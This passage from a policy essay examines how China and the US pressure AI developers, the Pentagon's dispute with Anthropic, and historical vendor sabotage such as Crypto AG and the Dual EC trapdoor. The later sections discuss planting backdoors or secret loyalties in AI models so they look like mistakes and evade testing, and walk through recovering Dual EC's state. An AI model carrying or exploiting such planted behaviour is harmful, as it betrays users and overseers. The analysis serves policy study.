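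Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads these articles as imposing a real duty to assist, beyond earlier duties to guard against foreign spies. The law gives nobody an explicit right to refuse, and it doesn't define intelligence work or distinguish obstruction from failing to help. A company can complain about an abuse of power, but the law has no procedure for suspending a demand while the complaint is considered. Legislators removed the word "enterprises" from the draft, but Tanner doubted that this would protect companies much, because officials could approach their staff as individual citizens. NCSC, the US government's counterintelligence centre, similarly warns that Chinese law may force Chinese employees of American companies to assist with intelligence work.

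On the narrower reading, the duty is vague and perhaps limited to defensive work. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar who writes for China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that it was far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make people take part in gathering information. The law penalises obstruction but sets no penalty for declining to help, and the phrase "in accordance with the law" may mean that other statutes, such as the one on personal data, also apply. Daum takes Article 11 as the best guide to what intelligence work means. That article covers information that agencies collect about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China, to prevent or punish that conduct. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University likewise argued that the work must be defensive.

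On the strong reading, the law would be broader for AI developers than any of the secret powers in Britain, Australia or the United States, because it covers every organisation, imposes secrecy and involves no judge. It is still doubtful whether the law extends to changing a model. Copying a foreign user's files to an intelligence agency is recognisably intelligence work, though Daum's reading would require some link to a threat against China. Giving slanted answers about Taiwan gathers no information, and the government can already require that openly under the Interim Measures.

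Daum himself accepts that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever the statute means. This seems to me the stronger point, because a narrow reading of the statute protects a developer only if some institution will enforce it against an intelligence agency.

### Sabotage, foreign users and downloaded weights

Nothing in the Interim Measures or either standard requires a developer to make a model write insecure code, leak files or mislead a foreign customer. The 2025 standard requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, remove any they find and keep records. A developer that planted a backdoor on official orders would therefore be breaking a published rule. This is only modest reassurance, because a government that ordered a backdoor could also excuse the developer from inspecting for it.

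Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits the rules to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop models without offering such a service. However, the 2025 standard's appendix says the test questions should cover every language the service supports, such as English. A developer that follows this advice will train political behaviour into its English answers too, even if it had only users in China in mind. CEIAS reports official Chinese messaging even in English answers about other countries, though it tested hosted copies and could not tell how much of this came from the model weights.

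The Measures do not clearly cover weights released for download. The Measures define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to offer a service, including through a programming interface, and publishing a file is not obviously a service. The 2025 standard covers models that run on a user's own device by requiring official activation, a regularly updated keyword library and safety logs, but someone who downloads only the weights can run the model without any of these.

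Developers still have commercial reasons to release weights that comply. Many run a chatbot in China, and training a second, politically unrestricted version for foreigners would cost money and might attract official attention. The 2024 text also required a Chinese company that built a service on another developer's foundation model to use one already on file.

As the Measures stand, a laboratory that only publishes weights and offers no service to the mainland public appears to have no duty to file them. The government began to address this gap in 2026, with some disagreement about the direction. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Xi Jinping encouraged open source without conditions, while the planning ministry wanted compliance systems to accompany any sharing. Standards officials also started work on rules that would cover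 the release and reuse of open models. The House Homeland Security Committee also cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If the new rules require tests before release, they could extend the political requirements to weights that no one in China uses.

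## US procurement and open pressure on domestic developers

The United States has no counterpart to China's content rules, which a public chatbot must satisfy before launch. But the federal government is a large customer, and it can refuse to buy models it dislikes. Developers can also refuse to sell, so procurement is usually a gentler form of pressure than regulation. The pressure is harsher when the government penalises a developer for refusing, as it did with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2026. The government can also apply pressure without a contract, as in the voluntary White House accord on AI of September 2026.

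### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The text, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), complains of an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It directs agencies to buy only large language models developed in accordance with two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
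- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not skew its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The government argues that taxpayers should not pay for tools that sacrifice accuracy to a social agenda. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protecting Americans from biased outputs. The order does state that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. The obvious objection is that a neutrality rule that names only one ideology isn't very neutral, and that officials will decide what else counts as dogma.

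Vendors can meet part of the order's second principle fairly easily, by being open about a model's ideological judgments through disclosure of its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Under the order, agencies should avoid demanding the weights. A vendor might therefore comply by describing its model instead of changing it, although disclosure would not obviously excuse a model that skewed its answers towards a dogma.

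In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires them to ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies that want more detail can ask about training that affects factual accuracy, the system prompt, content filters, and the results of political bias tests. They can also ask whether the developer modified the model to comply with another government's regulations. A vendor might therefore have to disclose that it adapted a model to Chinese rules, but the list doesn't cover changes made to satisfy the US government.

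Contracts should make these requirements material to eligibility and payment. If a vendor breaches them and refuses to correct the problem after a reasonable period to do so, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Under the executive order, the vendor then pays the cost of removing the model. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

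### How the contract language softened

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, drafted a standard clause for AI contracts in 2026. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) points out that this was shortly after the government's break with Anthropic. The draft gave the government a licence to use a vendor's system for "any lawful Government purpose". It barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies, but it did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights.

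Those two provisions are compatible only if the refusals come from outside the model. A vendor can switch off a filter or waive a term of use without changing the weights. But if the model learned to refuse during post-training, a new system prompt may not stop the refusals, and the vendor could be required to give the government answers that the model won't produce.

Industry objected to much of the draft, and GSA revised it twice. The June revision limited the licence to the purposes of each contract, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final clause on 28 September; Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* cover it.

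| | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Vendor must ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped, and only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
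| Foreign AI | Banned | Vendors must favour US systems | Vendors must favour US systems |

The final clause dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgments. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had asked GSA to limit the neutrality duty to commercially reasonable efforts, so vendors got roughly what they wanted on this point. But the executive order still requires contracts to cover both principles, and it is unclear how an agency that relies on the GSA clause alone would satisfy the second.

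The government kept the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". Vendors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that vendors must also report a material violation within 72 hours of learning of it, and must disclose whether they modified a model at a foreign government's request. The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA plans a formal rulemaking.

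### One model for everyone, or a federal version

How a developer complies determines whether other users are affected. Adding a special system prompt for federal customers takes almost no work. A separately fine-tuned federal model takes more, because the developer has to train, test and host it, then do the same for each new release. Changing the shared model takes only one round of training, but every other customer receives the change too.

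A developer will therefore be inclined to put a change in the shared model when other customers would welcome it or not notice it, and to build a federal version when they would object. This makes harmless changes and subtle ones the most likely to spread beyond federal users. For example, a developer could easily train the shared model to admit uncertainty. Training it to avoid the concept of systemic racism would annoy many customers, and a system prompt could achieve some of the same effect for federal users alone.

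The rules mostly make it possible for vendors to offer the government a separate version of a model. OMB lists customisable system instructions among the controls an agency can ask about. GSA's March draft provided for testing the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and required vendors to reserve any model customised under the contract for the government's exclusive use. Anthropic already had a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security work. But MeriTalk reports that GSA has bought AI products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and others through OneGov, a programme of standardised terms and prices. Standardised deals give vendors less reason to build a separate version.

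There is little evidence of what vendors did. OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of political bias in their models in the autumn of 2025, but these don't show that the order changed anyone's training. No developer is known to have said it retrained a model to comply. A developer that did might have commercial reasons not to disclose it, and the disclosures OMB requires go to agencies rather than to the public.

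This secrecy makes it harder to distinguish open pressure from planting. A federal employee who uses a model with a neutrality prompt is not facing a planted behaviour in any meaningful sense, because the government published its demand. But the March draft let officials keep their test questions secret. If a developer adjusted the shared weights to score well on those tests and told only the contracting officer, the changes could count as planted, because users could read the demand but not find out which answers it had changed, as with China's unpublished keyword lists.

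### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

OMB's memorandum exempts national security systems. The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude without the company's restrictions, a demand unrelated to woke AI.

According to Anthropic's court papers, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. A $200 million contract followed in July. In September, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

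Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens privacy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he maintained the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

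The department worried that Claude might fail to do something lawful at a bad moment. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the department, reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. A later disagreement over a sensitive overseas operation added to the concern. Officials objected to limits that Anthropic had announced, and did not accuse the company of secretly tampering with the model.

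In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to give way, after which the department would either compel it under the Defense Production Act or designate it a supply-chain risk. Amodei said the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. He refused, and on 4 March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in two notices, each under a different law. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

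The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns an adversary who may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under this law in California, where Judge Rita Lin blocked it provisionally in March and struck it down in August. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she found that the government had acted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model.

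The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it in ways that disrupt its use. Anthropic challenged this designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and lost two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

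The majority reached that reading by taking "manipulate" broadly, to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treated a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Her reading seems more natural to me, since the word comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage. On the majority's reading, a foreign agent who hid a backdoor in a model and a company that published its terms of use could both meet the definition. But the majority also had a practical point, that a commander whose software stops working during an operation has the same problem whatever the vendor's motive.

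On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the department did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The majority had called the missing steps harmless because they would not have changed the decision. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed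 rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems, though the ruling does not bar other agencies from buying Claude.

### Could the Defense Production Act force a developer to retrain?

The government did not carry out its other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided what the Act allows here. The 1950 statute lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and serve them ahead of other customers. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful disobedience is a crime. The Biden administration used the Act's separate power to collect information when it required developers to report large training runs and safety results.

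This Act has no general rule requiring recipients to keep orders secret, unlike surveillance law, which allows secret assistance orders. A classified contract could still hide the details.

The government could have demanded the existing Claude without the two contractual limits. It would have argued that Claude is a service the department needs, and that a company cannot turn away a priority order because it dislikes the use. But the regulations let a supplier reject a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have called its usage policy one of those terms, and the government could have replied that the phrase means things like price and delivery. Either reading is possible. Even if the government had won, it might not have gained much, because lifting a contractual limit does not remove a refusal trained into the weights.

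An order to retrain the model would have been harder to defend. The Act mainly governs whose orders are filled first, and the regulations let a supplier reject an order for a product or service it does not provide. A Claude trained to help with autonomous killing is arguably a new product. Courts also expect clear authority from Congress before they find sweeping new powers in an old statute. Compelling engineers to train new behaviour into a model invites the free-speech objection that Apple raised when the FBI wanted it to write software.

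The government's best answer would have been to point to Claude Gov, since a company that already adapts a model for national security customers can't easily claim that it never performs such a service. The allocation power is also broadly worded and lets the president set the conditions he thinks necessary. Still, an order to fine-tune a version for one customer is easier to justify legally than an order to alter the model that everyone uses, because a separate copy could meet the same defence needs. Even if an order were lawful, its success would have depended on reluctant engineers doing good work.

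### Free speech and the government as customer

A developer that challenged the neutrality condition in court would first have to show that the condition restricts protected speech. The First Amendment protects people and companies, not models, so the developer would argue that deciding how its model should answer is its own expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as expressive, which helps a developer that writes detailed guidelines for its model and trains it to follow them. But the Court did not decide whether this also applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Barrett wondered whether a judgment that a company delegates to an AI tool is still a human's expression. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that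 a chatbot's output was speech. The developer has a stronger claim when the output reflects a political tone it deliberately trained than when nobody at the company foresaw what the model would say.

The government has a good reply even if the claim succeeds, because it may choose what it pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court let it bar federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion, partly because the clinics could still do so outside the funded project. An agency that wants a nonpartisan tool for drafting briefings can similarly decline to buy a partisan one, since nobody has a constitutional right to a federal contract.

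The Supreme Court has limited how the government can use funding and contracts to control speech. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its own programme would say, but it could not use the money to control what the groups professed outside it. Under *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), officials generally cannot end a contract to punish the contractor for speaking on a matter of public concern, although courts weigh the government's interests as a buyer.

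Whether the neutrality condition reaches outside the programme depends largely on whether developers can offer a separate federal version. The executive order refers to how developers make a model, and the same model may serve millions of private users. A developer could argue that it cannot afford two versions, so the condition in effect regulates what it tells everyone. The government could answer that a vendor who alters its shared model to save money has made a business decision. I find the government's argument persuasive as long as a system prompt or a disclosure is enough to comply. It would be much weaker if agencies began to judge vendors by their public chatbots' answers or their executives' opinions.

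The Pentagon refused to buy from Anthropic, and its designation also controls which tools other companies use, though only in their work for the department. Hegseth's original announcement in February would have gone further by barring military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, which would have cut the company off from customers whose use of Claude has nothing to do with defence.

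The courts disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Lin found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the exclusion followed from the company's refusal of contract terms, which the government may treat as a reason to stop doing business with it. Anthropic refused the terms and publicly explained why in the same few weeks, so the timing alone cannot show whether the government was responding to the refusal or the criticism.

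## How governments have weakened technology through its vendors

The US government made its demands on Anthropic in public. Governments have also secretly persuaded or paid technology companies to weaken their products, or bought the companies to do so. Nobody has documented a secret order to alter an AI model, so the fear of one is based partly on these older cases, most of which involve encryption or telephone networks. The cases differ in whether the government owned, paid, ordered or deceived the vendor, how long the change stayed hidden, how it was discovered, and who else exploited it.

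### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the Washington Post, reconstructs the operation from the two agencies' internal histories.

In 1951 Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, in return for as much as $700,000 up front to cover lost sales. Crypto went from withholding good machines to selling sabotaged ones in 1967, when it released an electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, had designed. An NSA analyst had realised that a circuit's output could look endlessly random but repeat often enough for the agency's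 computers to find the pattern.

In 1970 the CIA and BND bought the company for about $5.75 million and hid the purchase behind shell companies. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates the joint ownership from June 1970 and the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994, after the BND sold its half for fear of exposure.

Crypto made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else. According to the BND history, the rigged algorithms had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if someone found the weakness, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". In 1982 Argentina suspected that its Crypto machines had exposed its messages during the Falklands War. Crypto's scientific adviser flew to Buenos Aires, blamed an outdated speech scrambler and called the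 main product unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

The company's own engineers were harder to fool. One of them, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic, and in 1977 the chief executive fired Frutiger. A year later the company hired Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it could not break, and 50 machines containing it left the production line before executives noticed. The company sold those machines to banks. The agencies then recruited a Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, who passed their designs to the engineers and had enough prestige to discourage questions.

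In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who didn't know the machines were rigged. After his release he told the Swiss press about his suspicions, and at least half a dozen countries suspended or cancelled contracts, though Iran resumed buying almost immediately. The public got proof of who owned the company only in February 2020, when reporters obtained the agencies' histories. This was fifty years after the purchase and two years after the CIA had sold off the company's assets.

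The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) then held an inquiry. It reported in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that the Swiss foreign intelligence service learned in autumn 1993 who owned the company and that it exported weak devices. The service kept the operation secret and collected technical details so that it could break the machines itself, later with American consent. It told no defence minister, even while the federal police were investigating the company in 1994 and 1995. The police gave up without establishing who owned it. The committee found the cooperation with the Americans lawful, but concluded that it made the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto did.

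Other countries benefited too. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation with commentary, describes an alliance of the Danish, Swedish, German, Dutch and French signals intelligence agencies that shared the weakened algorithms. Switzerland was not a member, and its own government had bought insecure devices from a second Swiss manufacturer, which the broadcaster SRF identified as Omnisec.

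### The trapdoor in Dual EC

The NSA supplied the design for Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, which became an official standard and was used by companies the NSA did not own. Dual EC was a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a small amount of true randomness into the long stream of numbers that encryption software needs for tasks such as making keys. Anyone who learns such a generator's internal state can predict everything it will produce. Software sends some of these numbers over the network unencrypted, so a secure generator must make it impossible to work out the state from an output.

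*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains how the generator works and how its designer could predict its output. The generator uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. Adding together s copies of a point P gives the point sP. A computer can easily calculate sP from s and P, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP on the curves in the standard.

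The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The secret state is a 256-bit number s, and x(·) stands for the first coordinate of a point. Starting from s₀, the generator does the following:

1. It moves to a new state, s₁ = x(s₀P).
2. It calculates r₁ = x(s₁Q), drops the first 16 bits and outputs the remaining 30 bytes.
3. For the next output it moves to s₂ = x(s₁P), and so on.

The point P is always a multiple of the point Q, so P = dQ for some number d. Finding d from the two points is infeasible, but whoever created them could know it. They could pick a secret number e and publish Q = eP, which makes d the inverse of e modulo the number of points on the curve.

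Now suppose that an eavesdropper knows d and sees one 30-byte output.

1. The eavesdropper tries all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. Each gives a candidate for r₁.
2. For each candidate, the curve's equation gives a point R with that first coordinate, if there is one. For the correct candidate, R = s₁Q. (R may also be the mirror image of that point, which leads to the same result.)
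3. Multiplying by d gives dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.
4. The first coordinate of that point is x(s₁P) = s₂, the generator's next state.

The eavesdropper can identify the correct candidate by checking them all against a little more output. They can then use s₂ to calculate every later output, including the ones that become secret keys, without ever learning s₁.

In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at the US standards institute NIST, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is enough to calculate d. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q that would have made it much harder for the designers to know d, and had forbidden him to discuss the idea publicly. NIST nevertheless adopted Dual EC in June 2006. The standard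 explained how users could generate their own points, but only products that used the published points could get federal certification.

A 2007 revision made the trapdoor more useful. Software could mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request. In the first version, this often broke the link between an output and the next state. The revision restored the link by updating the state again at the end of each request. The official purpose of the change was to protect the latest output if someone later stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have done this without repairing the trapdoor.

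Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in May 2014 that the agency had wanted the algorithm for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. He also claimed that no one had shown the attack working in real life. But a month earlier, a team that included Bernstein and his co-authors had demonstrated it against several widely used software libraries. Since they did not have the real d, they replaced the standard's points with their own. On a cluster of 16 processors, the fastest attack took under three seconds, and the slowest against an unmodified library took about three hours.

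### RSA's default and Juniper's second lock

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible trapdoor at a conference in August 2007. NIST kept the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. RSA Security kept Dual EC as the default generator in BSAFE, a library that other companies built into their products. In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly adopted a flawed generator. If both the report and the denial are true, the NSA paid RSA and also deceived it. NIST advised against Dual EC in September 2013 and removed it from the standard in 2015.

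Meanwhile, somebody else had exploited the design. Customers used Juniper Networks' NetScreen devices for virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links between offices. These devices ran Dual EC with Juniper's own Q, which should have shut the NSA out if the agency did not know the matching d. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software. One change let an outsider log in as an administrator. The other replaced Juniper's Q with a different one, which let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic.

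ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) compares this to changing the locks on a door that already had a backdoor key. Juniper had changed the locks once, and then an intruder apparently changed them again. Cryptography Engineering's *On Juniper backdoor* (2015) dates the intruder's change to 2012 and stresses that it was small, since the intruder replaced parameters and left the encryption code largely alone. Juniper had claimed in 2013 that its software contained protection against this kind of attack, but *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, found that the protection did not work. Since 2008, anyone who had chosen Juniper's Q so as to know d could have decrypted the traffic. It is not publicly known whether anybody did. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed a group linked to the Chinese government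 for the 2012 change, but Juniper has not publicly named a culprit.

### Export-grade encryption and the Clipper chip

The United States also weakened encryption openly. Until the late 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, so most software for foreign customers had to use short keys, typically 40 bits for the cipher and 512 bits for RSA, a method of exchanging keys. Netscape, for example, offered Americans a browser with strong encryption and everyone else a version with weaker encryption. The government largely lifted these limits in 2000, but many web servers still supported the weak modes because nobody had switched them off.

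In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could change the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server then replied with a 512-bit key, which several major browsers accepted because of bugs. Breaking the key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of web servers with trusted certificates were initially vulnerable.

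Two months later a related attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so even browsers without the bug were at risk. It targeted Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys. After spending a week on calculations for a widely used 512-bit number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. The government had meant the weak keys to let American intelligence read foreigners' communications, but fifteen years after it relaxed the rules, they left Americans vulnerable to anyone with modest resources.

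In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which was meant for encrypted telephones. The NSA designed it around a secret cipher. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. The scheme was voluntary, but officials hoped government purchases would make it the standard.

AT&T built a Clipper telephone, but few customers wanted it. Foreign buyers had no reason to choose a device whose key the US government held, and Crypto AG's customers might have been equally reluctant if they had known its machines were rigged. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that Clipper users could also evade the surveillance. Each call carried a data field that identified the chip's key to investigators, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop anyone from forging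 it. With about 65,000 attempts, a user could find a false field that passed the check, then use the strong encryption without giving investigators access. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996.

### Wiretap systems in Athens and America

Telephone companies in many countries must be able to carry out authorised wiretaps. Ericsson had supplied Vodafone Greece with switches whose software included interception functions, though Vodafone had not bought the system for managing and recording their use. In 2004, around the time of the Athens Olympics, intruders installed software that activated these functions. The software copied calls from about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's, to prepaid mobile phones.

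The intruders exposed the operation by mistake. In January 2005 they apparently updated their software, and the update stopped some text messages from being delivered. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the hidden program in March. Vodafone promptly removed it, so the police lost a chance to trace the intruders. The government told the public in February 2006. Greek authorities later issued an arrest warrant for a former CIA officer, but no court has established who was responsible or whether employees helped.

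The more recent American case involves the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a 1994 law that requires carriers to build interception into their networks. In 2024 American officials and journalists revealed that a Chinese state-linked group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several large carriers. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records, obtained private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. China denied involvement. The hackers do not appear to have got in through the wiretap systems, but those systems gave them a good reason to search the networks, because Chinese intelligence could use a list of surveillance targets to learn which of its agents the FBI had identified.

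### How far the comparison with AI models goes

| Case | Vendor's part | Time before public exposure | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Paid, then secretly owned | About 50 years from the purchase | Several European services |
| Dual EC in RSA's library | Reportedly paid, says it was deceived | 6 to 9 years | Anyone who obtained d |
| Juniper's replaced Q | An intruder's victim | About 3 years | Anyone who obtained the new d |
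| Athens | Victims, as far as anyone has shown | About 18 months | Unknown |
| Salt Typhoon | Legally required to build the wiretap systems | Probably a year or more | The hackers were the unintended users |

Crypto AG is the closest precedent for a developer that secretly alters its own model. Governments with powers to demand secret assistance, such as those of Britain, Australia and the United States, might not need to buy the company if those powers cover the change they want. They would still have to deal with employees like Caflisch, because AI laboratories employ many researchers who study how models behave, and some of them would be likely to ask about a strange result. Widman's role suggests that one trusted person could get around this by supplying a dataset or training method that colleagues had no reason to question. Only that person would need to know its purpose.

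A behaviour planted in an AI model would probably be even easier to deny. The coding model that Banerjee and Aarne imagine would satisfy the BND's rule that a weakness should look like a mistake. Developers also often don't know why their models behave in a certain way, so a developer could plausibly claim ignorance.

Whether others can reuse a planted behaviour depends on what kind it is. Outsiders might discover a backdoor's trigger, and an intruder in the developer's training process might be able to replace it, much as Juniper's intruder substituted a new Q. A secret loyalty to one government would be harder for a rival to redirect without retraining the model, although the rival might still trick the model into treating work for the rival as work for that government.

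The comparison with AI models is weakest on inspection. Shumow and Ferguson found the trapdoor by doing algebra on a published standard, before any document about it had leaked. Juniper's customers could in principle compare the constants in new and old versions of the software. Nobody can check a model's weights in either way, because there is no specification for what they should be and ordinary retraining changes billions of them. Testers can only try the inputs they think of and compare the model's behaviour with what the developer promised.

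But a planted behaviour is also less precise than a mathematical trapdoor. The attack on Dual EC always works for someone who has d and enough output, and is infeasible for anyone without d. A model that has learned a behaviour from examples may show it when it shouldn't, fail to show it when the attacker needs it, or lose it when a customer trains the model further. An eavesdropper can also use d without touching the victim's computer, whereas a model usually has to write the bad code or give the slanted answer, which the victim may keep.

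Many of Crypto's customers used its machines for decades, so one sabotaged design could yield intelligence for years. AI developers replace their models far more often, so a government would have to get the behaviour into each new version and risk discovery each time.

All of these operations gave someone access to communications, and none changed what a product told its users. They therefore give much more reason to worry about models that leak data or write exploitable code than about models that spread a government's opinions.

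### The cases nobody has found

The known cases often came to light by luck. A bad software update exposed the Athens wiretaps, and in 2024 an engineer who was curious about slow logins found the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression library. Other cases almost certainly remain secret. Miller reports that the CIA secretly acquired a second encryption company and propped up a third, but the histories he read give no details. According to a fact sheet the Swiss committee received in 2007, many manufacturers built weaknesses into devices for some of their customers.

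These precedents don't show that such operations usually succeed. A company that quietly refuses to cooperate also leaves little trace, as does a scheme that an agency abandons because its engineers can't make it work. Without knowing how many governments tried and how many vendors refused, nobody can use these precedents to estimate the probability that a particular AI model contains a planted behaviour.

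The sample is also heavily American. Much of what the public knows about Crypto AG and Dual EC comes from leaked American documents and from journalists who were free to publish them, so the lack of an equally detailed Chinese or Russian case is weak evidence that those governments have not interfered with their vendors. The American cases are also limited evidence about Chinese developers. Salt Typhoon is the only Chinese operation here that its victims' government has officially confirmed, and it involved breaking into foreign companies, not enlisting a Chinese one.

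## Placing or recruiting insiders at AI laboratories

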